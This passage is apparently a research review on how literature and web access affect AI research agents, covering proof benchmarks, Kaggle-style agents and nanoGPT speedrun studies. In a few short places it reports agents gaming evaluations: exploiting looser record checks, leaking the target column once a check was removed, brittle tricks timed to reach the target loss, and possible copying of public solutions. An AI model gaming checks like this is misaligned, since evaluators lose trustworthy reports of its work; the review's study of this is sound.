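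To reduce the role of memory, the researchers wrote 335 new questions. Each depends on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days, about topics such as films, earthquakes or software flaws. Without tools, every model scored below 2% on them. With search, 11 models scored 28.0% to 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on the original questions. People solved 30% of the original questions and 31% of the new ones, so the new set was apparently no harder for someone who had to look everything up.

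This is good evidence that prior knowledge inflates scores on search tests, though it had a smaller effect on how the models ranked. Models that did well on the old questions usually did fairly well on the new ones too. The rank correlation between the two sets was 0.74, compared with 0.87 between the old questions and a similar set in Chinese.

If agents use the research literature in the same way, a search ban would hurt their performance only a little on topics they already know and much more on recent work. That assumption is quite uncertain, because these questions have short factual answers and don't require adapting a method or running an experiment. Search also helped substantially on the original questions, raising MiniMax M2.5's score by 28.5 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 49.4.

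### Literature work in real research sessions

The search tests show what agents can do when asked to find things, but not how often researchers ask them to. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) contains 75 tasks built from researchers' recorded sessions with agents. Each task begins partway through a real project, including its unfinished files and failed attempts, and the agent's work is scored against a hidden checklist. The agent has internet access if the original session did.

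Lin and colleagues group the literature work in these sessions under a stage called Survey, which accounts for 111 of the 1,173 checklist items and appears in 26 of the 75 tasks. The stage includes searching for papers, verifying citations and extracting key points, but also defining the research problem, so literature work alone makes up a smaller share. Some uses of earlier work, such as adapting published methods and integrating open-source components, fall under other stages.

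These proportions are a poor guide to how often researchers need the literature in general, because Lin and colleagues selected requests that were reasonably difficult and had checkable outcomes. A quick question about a paper might meet neither criterion.

The seven models tested did comparatively well on the Survey stage. On average, they passed every Survey item in 77.7% of the tasks that had any, compared with 59.5% for design and 57.4% for running experiments. Part of the difference arises because a task with Survey items has about four of them, while a task with design items has six or seven, which gives the agent more chances to fail.

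The checklist covers the finished work, not how much an agent read, so an agent could satisfy some items from memory. But a few of the failures clearly involve misusing sources. One model, revising a review of cuproptosis (cell death caused by copper), cited research on resistance to a different form of cell death as though it described the same mechanism.

In another task, the agent had to repair a training program so that it followed a paper in the project's files. Two runs got the program training again. One followed the paper's method and passed all 20 checklist items. The other changed how the method aligned coordinates, labelled overlapping regions and calculated errors, and passed 16.

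## Experiments that add or withhold papers and ideas

An experiment can measure how much the literature helps an agent by giving the same agent the same tasks in every condition, or arm, and changing only its access to knowledge. The clearest recent example comes from mathematics. The machine learning experiments are mostly older, and some change several things at once.

### No web, abstracts or the live web

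*PACE* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces an agent of the same name for proving mathematical statements and a benchmark called ResearchProofBench, which has 51 proof tasks from 24 published papers in applied mathematics, mostly about optimization. Each task states one theorem, lemma or proposition and the necessary definitions. The agent must write a proof without being given the paper's title or the published proof.

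The same agent, running on GPT-5.6-sol, attempted all 51 tasks in three arms. In the no-web arm, it could not search. In the frozen arm, a search tool returned only the titles and abstracts of arXiv papers, in versions from before the answer became public. In the live arm, the agent could use the ordinary web. A second model, GPT-6 Astra, graded the proofs.

| Access | Complete proofs | Share of 51 tasks | Average proof score |
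|---|---|---|---|
| No web | 18 | 35.3% | 70.3 |
| Frozen abstracts | 20 | 39.2% | 75.2 |
| Live web | 29 | 56.9% | 80.8 |

The proof score is out of 100 and gives partial credit for steps on a hidden checklist.

The abstracts added two proofs, which is too few to show an effect. Each arm had one graded attempt per task, and agents' results vary from run to run. In the most favourable case, the agent kept all 18 of its earlier proofs and gained two. If luck alone decided which arm won a task, the arm with abstracts would still win both of those extra tasks a quarter of the time. The 4.9-point rise in the average score is a little more encouraging, but it comes from the same attempts.

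Even a firm result would apply only to abstracts, not whole papers. An agent can learn from an abstract that somebody has proved a certain bound, and perhaps roughly how. But abstracts rarely list every assumption, and an agent that cites a published theorem has to show that the theorem applies, which would often require the full text.

Luck is a less plausible explanation for the nine proofs that the live web added. If 15 tasks changed outcome between the frozen and live arms, 12 for the better and 3 for the worse, chance would produce a split at least that favourable only about 2% of the time.

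The cause of the improvement is much less clear, because the live web added several things at once. The agent could now read the full text of earlier papers, papers from after the date limit, and textbooks and other pages outside arXiv. It could also find the published proofs. Miao and colleagues acknowledge this, and used frozen abstracts when comparing PACE with other systems.

The scores are consistent with copying but don't prove it. In the frozen arm, the 31 incomplete proofs averaged about 59 points. Raising nine of them to 100 would lift the overall average by about 7 points, and the actual rise was 5.7. The live web therefore seems to have helped the agent finish particular proofs more than it improved the agent's work in general. The agent could have finished them by finding the published proof, but also by finding one missing lemma in an older paper.

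If all nine extra proofs came from leaked solutions, the rest of the literature added only the two proofs from the frozen arm. If none did, it added 11. Its effect is therefore between 4 and 22 percentage points, before allowing for chance. Two more arms would narrow this range: one with the full texts of papers from before the date limit, and one with the live web but without the source papers.

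Miao and colleagues have a scheme for labelling what each retrieved text supplied: a definition, an applicable result, a mechanism that still needs a derivation, or the requested answer. Applying those labels to the agent's search records in the live arm would show how many of the 29 proofs relied on a retrieved answer.

None of the three arms controls for recall, so GPT-5.6-sol may have remembered some of the proofs even without the web. This would make every arm look better and probably shrink the differences between them.

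The agent's workflow mattered more than the abstracts did. With the same model and the same frozen search, simply asking for a proof produced 11 complete proofs, while PACE produced 20 and four other setups produced between 9 and 17. If the workflow varies along with access to literature in an experiment, researchers could easily mistake one effect for the other.

### From proofs to machine learning

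Optimization theory is close to machine learning, and some of the tasks concern methods that machine learning researchers use. But writing a proof differs from improving a model in ways that affect how much reading papers helps.

An agent on a proof task is given the theorem it has to prove, but an agent on a machine learning task usually has to discover which method works. Knowing what other people have tried may help most with that choice, and the proof tasks don't measure this benefit. However, a machine learning agent can often test an idea by training a small model, so experiments can replace some reading. We therefore can't tell from the proof results whether reading helps more or less on machine learning tasks.

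An agent that finds a published proof has little left to do except write it out, but one that finds a machine learning method in a paper still has to write working code and train the model, unless it also finds the repository. An abstract may reveal more in machine learning, though, because it often names the method that worked, while a mathematical abstract can state a theorem without explaining the proof.

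For these reasons the effect sizes probably don't carry over. But the live arm would still be hard to interpret for any task based on a published paper, because the web has both useful background and a ready answer.

### Giving agents ideas

An experimenter can also skip the search and give the agent an idea directly. *MLRC-BENCH* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) did this with seven competitions from machine learning conferences, and ResearchGym and the nanoGPT speedrun did the same with hints. The models used are now old, so the results are best treated as historical.

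They put each agent's result on a common scale:

score = 100 × (agent's result − baseline result) / (top human result − baseline result)

An agent scores 0 if it only matches the starter code, 100 if it matches the best human entry, and below 0 if it makes the starter code worse. The best agent, running on an experimental Gemini model, averaged 9.3, so it closed 9.3% of the gap between the starter code and the best human entry.

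In the experiment with ideas, a GPT-4o agent worked alone, with human ideas taken from leading papers and top competitors' reports, or with ideas from another AI agent, which ran on OpenAI's o1 and drew on the relevant literature. The table gives the best of eight attempts in each case.

| Competition | No added idea | Human idea | AI idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall prediction | 47.5 | 12.3 | 39.4 |
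| Recovering backdoor triggers | 10.4 | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Merging language models | 2.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Product recommendation | 0.6 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| Locating actions in video | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Learning from few images | −4.9 | −4.9 | −4.9 |
| Machine unlearning | −18.0 | 6.8 | 11.8 |
| Average | 5.4 | 3.5 | 7.1 |

Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues fairly conclude that added ideas did not consistently help. The results do not show that human ideas hurt, because the order of the averages depends on a single competition. Without rainfall prediction, the averages become −1.6 with no added idea, 2.1 with a human idea and 1.7 with an AI idea. On four of the seven competitions, no arm moved more than 5 points from the baseline.

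The human ideas went well beyond ordinary background knowledge, since some came from people who had done well in the same competition. They still didn't give the agent the full answer, because it had to turn a description into code. GPT-4o apparently benefited little from being told what the winners did.

Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools*, tested paper summaries on a more practical job. Their agent, ToolMaker, turns a research project's public code into a function that another model can call. It installs the software, writes the function and fixes errors until the function runs. They tested it on 15 tasks, mostly medical, with GPT-4o as the underlying model. In one version of the test, GPT-4o also read the project's paper and wrote a summary for the task.

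The summaries did not raise the success rate. ToolMaker built 12 working tools without them and 11 with them, a difference that could easily be luck. But with them, the average number of actions per tool fell from 21.8 to 18.1 and the average cost from $0.94 to $0.71. On one task, training a classifier on pathology slides, the agent needed 15 actions with the summary and 33 without it.

The agent had the project's code in both arms, so a summary could add little new information. The summary could still save time by explaining what the code was for. On a task with a tight limit on steps or money, that saving could lead to a better result, but a benchmark that records only success or failure would not capture it.

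### Agents with a knowledge base

Kaggle competitions provide a more direct test for machine learning, because people have published thousands of posts explaining their solutions. *AutoMind* (Luo, Ou and colleagues, 2025) gave an agent a knowledge base of 3,237 such posts about 455 competitions, together with recent conference papers. The agent uses the papers to draft its first solutions and the posts to improve them.

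They tested the agent on 15 competitions from MLE-bench, with 24 hours per attempt and three attempts per competition. With DeepSeek-V3, it beat an average of 41% of the human competitors with the knowledge base and 33% without it. AIDE, an established agent that explores many versions of a program, beat 36% with the same model, so the agent outperformed AIDE only when it had the knowledge base.

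The knowledge base raised the share of people the agent beat from 54% to 65% on the easy competitions and from 21% to 33% on the medium ones, but only from 24% to 26% on the hard ones. There were only 15 competitions in all, so these differences between levels may be noise. On the medium competitions, where Luo and colleagues recorded progress every hour, the agent with the knowledge base stayed ahead throughout the 24 hours, so more time for experiments did not make up for the missing knowledge within that period.

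They also added two competitions from 2024, because the model had probably seen the older ones in training. In one, the agent had to identify which papers in an author's profile really belonged to that author. It scored 0.50 without the knowledge base, equivalent to random guessing, and 0.58 with it. In the other, the agent had to predict which small molecules bind to certain proteins, and its score rose from 0.19 to 0.39 with the knowledge base.

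On the molecule task, the agent retrieved two papers about predicting how drugs bind to their targets and combined ideas from them into a network that looked for frequent molecular fragments. Without the knowledge base, it computed summary statistics of the molecules and used a much simpler network. The agent's use of the papers is close to what open-book tasks are supposed to reward, since neither paper was a solution to the competition and the agent had to adapt both.

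The two papers date from 2018 and 2021, so DeepSeek-V3's training data probably included their ideas. If so, the knowledge base served partly as a reminder. A model may have learned a method and still fail to recall it when it would be useful. In that case, removing the literature also makes the knowledge in the model's weights harder to use.

### Whether the source held the answer

The AutoMind comparison would mean little if the agent had looked up winning solutions to the test competitions, so Luo and colleagues remove posts about the target competition from the search results before the agent sees them. A post about a very similar competition or a paper that used the same dataset could still get through. The gain is therefore evidence that related solutions help, though some of them may have needed little adaptation.

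Leaving the test competitions out when building the collection is safer because the experiment then doesn't rely on a filter during the run. *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (2026) mentions two examples. In one, a system started with strategies from 407 Kaggle competitions, none of them in its benchmark. In the other, a comparison, an agent was given a database built from 24 competitions, all from 2021 or later and outside the test set. Near-duplicates are still possible, but an evaluator can check for them once, before any agent runs.

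Open search is harder to check. *MLE-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that starts each task by using Google Search to find four suitable models, each with example code. The agent then improves one part of the program at a time and combines several solutions. In three attempts at each of 22 MLE-bench competitions, it won 29 medals (43.9% of attempts), while AIDE won 17 (25.8%) using the same model, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

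This is a large difference, but the two agents differ in more than search. Without the step that combines solutions, the medal rate was 37.9%. The remaining 12-point lead over AIDE is only about one and a half times its standard error, and it still includes the effects of a different way of revising code and several automatic checks, as well as search.

The models the agents chose are better evidence that search mattered. In image classification competitions, AIDE mostly used ResNet, a network design from 2015. MLE-STAR mostly used newer designs, such as EfficientNet from 2019 and the vision transformer from 2021. Its medal rate in those competitions was 37%, against 26% for AIDE. Gemini 2.0 Flash's training data surely covered both newer designs, so here too the search may have helped mainly by steering the agent away from a familiar default.

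Nam and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have trained on public discussions of the test competitions. They had a language model compare the agent's solutions with Kaggle discussions, and it judged the solutions sufficiently novel. This check is weak, because a solution can look new overall and still depend on one trick from a winning post. The agent also searched the web, where the same discussions were posted, so a search for a good model for a named competition could easily turn up somebody's solution, despite MLE-bench's rule against looking at such solutions.

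### How weak execution hides useful knowledge

An idea raises a score only if the agent can implement it. Suppose an agent working alone thinks of an idea worth 10 points and implements it correctly in 80% of attempts. If failed attempts score nothing, it averages 8 points. Now suppose researchers give it a winner's idea worth 40 points, which it implements correctly in only 20% of attempts. It again averages 8 points, so the experiment shows no benefit even though the winner's idea is worth four times as much.

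An agent that was better at programming would get a different result from the same experiment. If it implemented each idea successfully 80% of the time, it would average 8 points with its own idea and 32 with the winner's.

Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues explain their own result this way, saying that agents struggled both to think of ideas and to implement them. This explanation is a little harder to accept because they scored the best of eight attempts. If each attempt independently had a 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in eight would be 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. At 2% per attempt, it would be only 15%. Weak execution can therefore explain the missing benefit only if the success rate per attempt was much lower than 20%, or if GPT-4o kept failing in the same way. The ideas may also have been too brief, or a poor fit for the time limits.

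The AutoMind experiments measure how much execution matters. For complicated plans, the agent normally writes its code in small steps and tests each one. When Luo and colleagues made it write everything in one pass, the share of people it beat on the medium competitions fell by 13.2 points, about as much as the 11.8-point drop from removing the knowledge base. One-pass coding also reduced the share of valid solutions by 27.6 points, compared with 5.6 for removing the knowledge base, which means many plans failed before anyone could learn whether they were good.

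Wölflein and colleagues saw an extreme case with OpenHands, a general software agent they compared with ToolMaker. It built only three of the 15 tools, with or without a summary of the paper. Its installation script crashed on seven tasks, where knowing more about the paper's method would not have been much use without the software installed.

MLE-STAR's lead also came partly from making valid submissions more often, in 95.5% of attempts against 78.8% for AIDE. Among valid submissions, the medal rates were about 46% and 33%, so the gap was 13 points instead of 18.

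A subtler failure occurs when the agent tests an idea badly. In one competition, Nam and colleagues switched off the check that stops an agent from using information it shouldn't have. The agent then built features from the column it was supposed to predict. Its accuracy on its own validation data rose from 81.9% to 86.8%, while its accuracy on the real test fell from 80.3% to 73.4%. An agent misled this way could reject a good idea from a paper because a worse one scored higher in validation.

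Poor retrieval, which Zhang and colleagues found in TaxoBench, can also make knowledge seem less useful than it is. An agent may even do worse if it finds the wrong papers.

*AgenticSciML* (2025) reports a three-arm experiment with a system in which several language models propose, criticize and program methods for scientific problems. The system has a knowledge base of 70 entries with example code. The test problem was to approximate a function with jumps. All three arms began with the same program, whose error was 0.283.

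| Knowledge base | Lowest error reached |
|---|---|
| Relevant entries | 0.0015 |
| None | 0.0034 |
| Random entries | 0.0303 |

The system's error with relevant entries was less than half its error with no entries. With random entries, the error was almost nine times as high as with none, because the system kept adding techniques meant for other kinds of problems and later had to remove some of them.

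The best program divided the problem between two small networks and learned when to switch from one to the other. The knowledge base included this general approach, but for different equations. The system also found it without any entries, but after more failed attempts. As with ToolMaker, the entries seem to have saved the system effort on something it could partly work out without them.

Each arm was run only once, on one problem, so the twofold difference between relevant entries and none may be luck. The harm from random entries looks less likely to be luck, but it overstates the risk of ordinary searching, because the random arm supplied an entry every time, while the system's normal search can return nothing when it finds no relevant entry.

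## The nanoGPT speedrun with hints, with the open web and with no internet

Researchers have tested agents on the nanoGPT speedrun with different levels of access to outside knowledge. Some agents got a description of the next improvement, some could read other people's submissions, and some had no outside sources. The task was nearly the same across these tests, but the models and budgets differed, so differences in score may not be due to outside knowledge alone.

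### How the contest works

Contestants train a language model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, until its loss on held-out web text falls to 3.28. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. A loss of 3.28 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−3.28, or about 4%.

On the main track, everyone uses eight H100 GPUs and the fastest training run wins. Contestants may change the network, the optimizer and the low-level code, and the code behind every record is public. The record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 86 seconds in March 2026. In June, according to a post collected on Backlist, an AI system built by the company Recursive lowered it from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) describes cutting the time from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds in October by giving the network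 hints based on n-grams (short sequences of tokens).

The optimizer track counts training steps instead of seconds. An optimizer is the rule that turns the errors on each batch of text into changes to the model's weights. Contestants can change only the optimizer, its schedules, the initial weights and a few related settings; the model and data are fixed. There is no time limit, so a slow optimizer can win if it needs fewer steps.

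Most submissions to the optimizer track start from Muon, an optimizer that came out of the main track. Muon uses repeated matrix multiplications, called the Newton-Schulz iteration, to give the update to each weight matrix roughly the same strength in every direction. Switching to a faster software library can set a record on the main track but doesn't help on the optimizer track, where the useful things to find online are optimizer ideas and code that implements them.

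### Where the winning ideas came from

Most of the speedup on the main track came from ideas brought in from elsewhere. In April 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI agents, published a note that sorts the first 77 records by origin. Imported ideas directly apply a technique from a paper or library, adapted ideas significantly change existing work, and invented ideas originated in the speedrun.

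Imported ideas made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas 3.0 times and invented ideas 1.6 times, which multiply to roughly the total speedup of 31. On a logarithmic scale, imported ideas account for a little over half of the progress and invented ones for about a seventh. Record 12, for example, made training 30% faster mainly by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released component of the PyTorch library. One researcher assigned the categories with help from Claude Code, so their boundaries are rough, but this is much more direct evidence of reuse in machine learning than citation counts or surveys of what researchers read.

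Only one of the first 20 records was an invention (Muon), compared with a third of the later ones. METR attributes this to early contestants catching up with published research. A task that starts from an old, simple script therefore rewards known techniques, and a current model probably remembers most of them. Starting from the latest record leaves fewer known techniques to add, so both recall and reading should help less.

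The effort saved by borrowing is harder to estimate. METR (2026) later had a language model estimate the human work behind each speedrun record. By its estimates, a 1% speedup took about 2 hours with an imported idea and roughly eight times as long with an invented one. Interviews with two leading contributors about six of their records showed no such saving. The three records that drew clearly on outside papers took 61 hours for a combined 3.6% improvement, or about 17 hours per 1%. The other three took 81 hours for 6.2%, or about 13 hours per 1%. Six records are too few to settle the question, and all six came after most of the easily imported ideas had been used.

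One of the two contributors tries to keep up with new papers, while the other, who has 18 records, rarely reads them and prefers to look for oddities in the trained weights. So a person can set records without much reading, although this contributor started from a script full of other people's ideas.

### Hints in 2025

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can reproduce known improvements from the contest's early history. Its 19 tasks come from the first 21 main-track records. In each task, the agent gets the code of one record and tries to match the speed of the next. It gets either no hints or one or more of the following: pseudocode for the change, a plain-language description of it, or a short paper about it.

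The score is the share of the human speedup that the agent recovers:

share = (old record's time − agent's time) / (old record's time − new record's time)

If people cut the time from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent reaches 9, it has recovered 50% of the speedup. Without hints, no agent averaged more than 20%. The table gives the results with hints, averaged over the five search methods that Zhao and colleagues tried with each model.

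| Hint | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 41% | 13% | 19% | 13% |
| Description | 20% | 7% | 16% | 9% |
| Short paper | 16% | 13% | 18% | 18% |
| Pseudocode and description | 33% | 24% | 19% | 16% |
| All three | 36% | 34% | 20% | 23% |

These hints went well beyond background knowledge because they specified which change to make, and the pseudocode was close to the answer. Even so, the best combination of model, hints and search method recovered only 46% of the speedup. For o3-mini, the short paper was the least useful hint, although it most resembles what an agent would find by reading the literature.

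DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it wrote faulty code when it tried to implement complicated changes, whereas an agent without hints often left the script unchanged, so its performance didn't drop. MLRC-BENCH found the same execution problem with GPT-4o.

They also tested whether missing knowledge explained the agents' poor results on record 12. FlexAttention came out in August 2024, possibly after the training cutoffs of o3-mini and R1, so they added a blog post about it, with examples, to the agents' instructions. This apparently didn't help either model. The share recovered fell from 10% to 6% for o3-mini and from 9% to 7% for R1.

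All four models are now old, and rerunning the benchmark with newer ones would raise a different problem, because they may have memorized some of the records. When METR asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 about the speedrun, both named specific records from late 2024 and early 2025, including records 13, 14 and 18. In a trial run that started from record 12, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and began with the change behind record 14. GPT-5.5 never mentioned remembering any records, but its changes closely resembled those behind records 18, 22 and 24.

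The arm without hints was meant to show what agents could discover for themselves, but with a current model it would partly test recall, because the later records are already in the model's weights. METR discarded its runs from record 12 for this reason and started again from record 78, set in March 2026. No model METR tested showed knowledge of the records after 78.

### Agents that could read other people's submissions

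In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect let two agents, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7, work on the optimizer track for about two weeks in spring 2026. They made about 10,000 training runs, using around 14,000 GPU hours. Both could read past records and the contest's public submissions, including ones the organizers had not yet accepted.

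Claude reached the target loss in 2,930 steps and Codex in 2,950, while the best human result was 2,990. But both final recipes were based on human submissions. Prime Intellect concludes that the agents were very good at tuning and combining methods but needed new human records to keep improving.

For example, a contributor called nilin submitted Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that alters the update after the Newton-Schulz iteration, after Claude had stopped working. When Prime Intellect restarted Claude in a new session, Claude fetched nilin's submission and the related code, then added the method to a recipe that reached 3,100 steps. The 2,930-step recipe also used Contra-Muon, for the first 2,500 steps.

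Claude found the method largely by luck, because neither agent reliably checked for new submissions during a session. Claude read many submissions and code repositories, while Codex mostly read the local history of past records and its own notes. Before the agents exchanged notes, Claude had reached 3,100 steps and Codex 3,296. Their different reading habits may explain part of that gap, but the models and their working styles also differed.

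A score of 2,930 is therefore weak evidence of invention by itself. Someone who copied the best human recipe would have scored 2,990, so the agents contributed at most 60 steps, or 2%. About 20 steps came from a final round of removing components that had been making the recipe worse. This pruning is useful research, but it depended on having a human recipe to start from.

Prime Intellect also ran a session in which every idea had to pass a novelty check, so the agents could no longer just recombine the public records, published papers and their own earlier results. Neither agent improved on the baseline in this session.

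The result suggests that the agents' progress depended on known ideas, but it is weaker evidence that they cannot invent new ones. The rule was much stricter than the contest, since two-thirds of the later main-track records in METR's list would have failed it. New ideas usually fail for people too. One of METR's interviewees spent about 20 hours on dead ends before finding an improvement. The agents may also have rejected good ideas because they tested them badly. In other sessions they sometimes tried a new optimizer without retuning the learning rate, and Codex stopped some runs before the schedule had finished.

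The novelty rule is stricter than an offline sandbox because it also forbids known methods that the agent remembers. It therefore rules out most of what contestants normally do.

### Agents with no internet

Prime Intellect suspected that its agents had focused too much on existing submissions, so it cut off the internet for its next study, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026). The study covers 153 runs with 18 models on the optimizer track. Each agent had eight H200 GPUs and a sandbox whose only outside connection was to the model itself. The agents started with a tuned baseline of 3,290 steps and the information that a better method existed, but no description of that method.

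To claim a record, the agent had to run its training recipe eight times on fixed random seeds. The average loss had to be below 3.27859, slightly under the target, so that a recipe would pass by luck alone only about once in a thousand attempts.

The best human claim was 2,600 steps, in a submission still awaiting acceptance. The table shows how far selected models closed the gap between 3,290 and 2,600 steps.

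| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Agent time | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days | 8.1% |

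The last column exaggerates some differences between models, because Prime Intellect continued only the most promising runs past the first day. After 24 hours, Fable 5 had closed 41% of the gap and was 35 steps ahead of Opus 5, while two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps. Fable 5's final 81.7% may also be slightly too low. The contest had accepted the baseline at 3,250 steps, and Prime Intellect's stricter check raised it to 3,290. If that check also added 40 steps to the human claim, Fable 5's share would be about 87%.

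None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Almost every model found the same successful techniques, and these all resembled published ones. They included better ways of scaling updates, limits on the size of weights, and averaging the weights near the end of training.

The models had probably learned these methods in training. With no document to consult, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote simulations of PSGD and Kimi K3 implemented SOAP, both published optimizers that appear by name in the logs. The names are stronger evidence than similarity alone, since a capable researcher might work out a standard technique independently. These agents were clearly using prior knowledge, so a score from such a run doesn't measure performance without it.

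Kimi K3's attempt at SOAP also shows that a remembered method can still need a lot of work. Its first version reached a loss of 4.79, compared with about 3.31 for Muon. The agent built a small artificial problem that reproduced the fault, found that SOAP's updates had become almost unrelated to the gradient, and fixed the code. The loss improved to 3.57, still far worse than Muon's, and the agent gave up on SOAP.

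Dropping SOAP may have been the wrong decision, because both final recipes from the spring experiment used it for part of the network. The spring agents had also dropped it early on, and Prime Intellect doubts that they tested it fairly. By the time they returned to it, they could see human submissions that used similar methods. A model whose training data covered SOAP gains little from reading the original paper. But that data won't include a recent report that somebody has got SOAP to work on this particular problem, so an offline agent has to find that out through its own experiments.

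The models' results differed mostly because of how they ran experiments. Weaker models rejected a whole family of methods after one trial, or took a crash as proof that the idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful normalization method to its own scaling bugs. Stronger models repeated borderline tests and retried rejected ideas after the recipe had changed. In about 60% of runs, the agent measured the random variation in the loss itself rather than trusting the estimate in its instructions, which was slightly too large. These runs tended to rank near the top. If all the models know roughly the same techniques, an offline task can compare their experimental skill fairly well, even though it doesn't separate that skill from knowledge.

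### Why the two Prime Intellect studies are not a controlled comparison

Fable 5 did better offline than either spring agent had done with the web. Almost everything besides internet access had also changed, so this is not evidence that losing the internet helped.

| | Spring experiment | August experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Outside sources | Public submissions, papers and code | None |
| Models | GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 | 18 models, many of them newer |
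| Starting point | Later sessions built on earlier ones | Tuned baseline for every run |
| Human involvement | About 100 interventions | Automatic prompts |
| Checks on records | Looser, which some agents exploited | Fixed seeds and a locked checking script |
| Best result | 2,930 steps | 2,726 steps |

The obvious explanation for the improvement is that the models are newer. They may be better at research, and their training data may include more recent work on optimizers. A memory test like METR's would show whether any of them could recall the optimizer track's records from training.

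GPT-5.5 took part in both studies, but even its results are hard to compare. It reached 2,950 steps in spring with web access and 3,234 in August without it. Going offline may not explain all of the gap, because the spring result came at the end of several sessions, after the agent had received Claude's notes and a supply of human recipes, while the August run lasted about a day. In its first spring session, before the exchange of notes, GPT-5.5 got only to 3,296 despite having web access. That session may have started from a weaker script, since the agents' early goal was to beat 3,500 steps.

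Prime Intellect tried a few August runs with a tool for searching papers, and its impression was that models were slightly more creative without it. This is worth following up, because an agent with easy access to other people's solutions may well stop looking for its own. But a few runs are very little evidence when two identical runs can differ by 54 steps.

In another offline test, Intology's NanoGPT-Bench, agents had about 2.7 days on eight H100s and recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress, according to Prime Intellect. That is far below Fable 5's 81.7%, but the two figures aren't comparable, because the studies measure progress against different stretches of the contest's history and gave agents different amounts of time. Fable 5 had closed only half as much of the gap after one day as it had after nearly nine.

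### Scoring progress beyond the public record

Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by giving the agent the best public solution and counting only the agent's improvements to it. *Progress over Points* (Jin, Hendryx and Nath, 2025) proposes this for AI benchmarks in general. It argues that a benchmark should use a goal researchers already care about, so that a better score is also scientific progress. Comparing models then becomes a secondary use.

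Their example is the main speedrun track. They started with the leading code from August 2025 and ran an evolutionary search, in which OpenAI's o3 repeatedly proposed changes to earlier programs. After about 900 programs, training time had fallen from 175.2 to 172.68 seconds (1.4%). The main change was to store some large weight matrices at lower numerical precision. Lower precision is a familiar way to speed up training, but nobody had yet made it work in the record code, so under this scoring it doesn't matter whether o3 remembered the idea or worked it out.

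This scoring puts into practice the position that public knowledge is "fair game", but it doesn't remove prior knowledge. METR's April note distinguishes direct contamination, where the model has seen the contest's own code, from indirect contamination through the wider literature. Starting from the latest record addresses direct contamination, but an agent can still get ahead by using a published technique that no contestant has tried.

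The record also has to be current. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an autonomous agent that chose the mathematical problem of building the largest possible code, a set of words that satisfies certain conditions. The agent relied on a paper published that year for the record, 215 words. An automatic audit found that other agents had since raised the public record from 216 to 223 in five weeks. The final result was 223 words, which the system correctly reported as a tie. Without the audit, it would have claimed a new record for rediscovering a public solution.

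If the agent has web access during a long run, an evaluator should compare its result with the best public record as of the end of the run. Otherwise the agent could copy a submission that appeared halfway through and get credit for the improvement. Claude's use of Contra-Muon shows that agents do pick up new submissions.

METR also points out a trade-off in choosing the starting record. Models may remember what came after an old record, while a recent one may already contain other agents' work, including the easy improvements that agents are good at finding. Record 78 was a compromise, since at least one earlier record was AI-generated.

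METR gave each of six models up to $10,000 for compute and model calls to speed up training, starting from record 78. After repeated checks, Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had found no real speedup. The contest's maintainer judged that 50% to 60% of the two leading models' speedup came from changes worth accepting. Some of the rest came from brittle tricks, such as freezing part of the network just before the model reached the target loss.

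To judge how hard a 1.5% improvement would be for a person, METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 of labour on each further 1%. It then looked for the budget at which a person would have achieved the same improvement as the agent, which it calls the expenditure horizon. Above that budget, a person achieves more than the agent for the same money. The expenditure horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5.

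This should make results from different points in the contest comparable, because a 1% gain counts for more when it costs people more. But the measure depends heavily on what a 1% gain costs people, which nobody knows well. If it costs $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon is only $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon is $14,400. The method also assumes that progress is fairly steady, which it was when METR did the study. Brunborg's entry later made training about six times as fast in a single step, and after a jump like that, the cost of earlier 1% gains is a poor guide to the cost of the next one.

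## Open web access on research questions with no published answer

In a contest like the nanoGPT speedrun, an agent with web access can always copy the public record. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing questions with no published answer, then letting the agent search without restriction. Three studies from 2026 did so, with 25 questions in total. Their results are good evidence of how well agents with web access do research, but much weaker evidence of how much the access helped.

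### Follow-ups to scientists' own papers

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collects 15 problems from ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, who proposed ways to follow up their own papers. Each idea had to be unpublished, as far as the scientist knew, and worth publishing if carried out well. Most of the problems are in physical sciences such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science.

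The agent gets the original paper, its code and data, and a detailed task description, and must run the experiments and write the follow-up paper. Lee and colleagues let it use the internet because they consider looking things up essential to research and because the scientists know of no published version of the follow-up.

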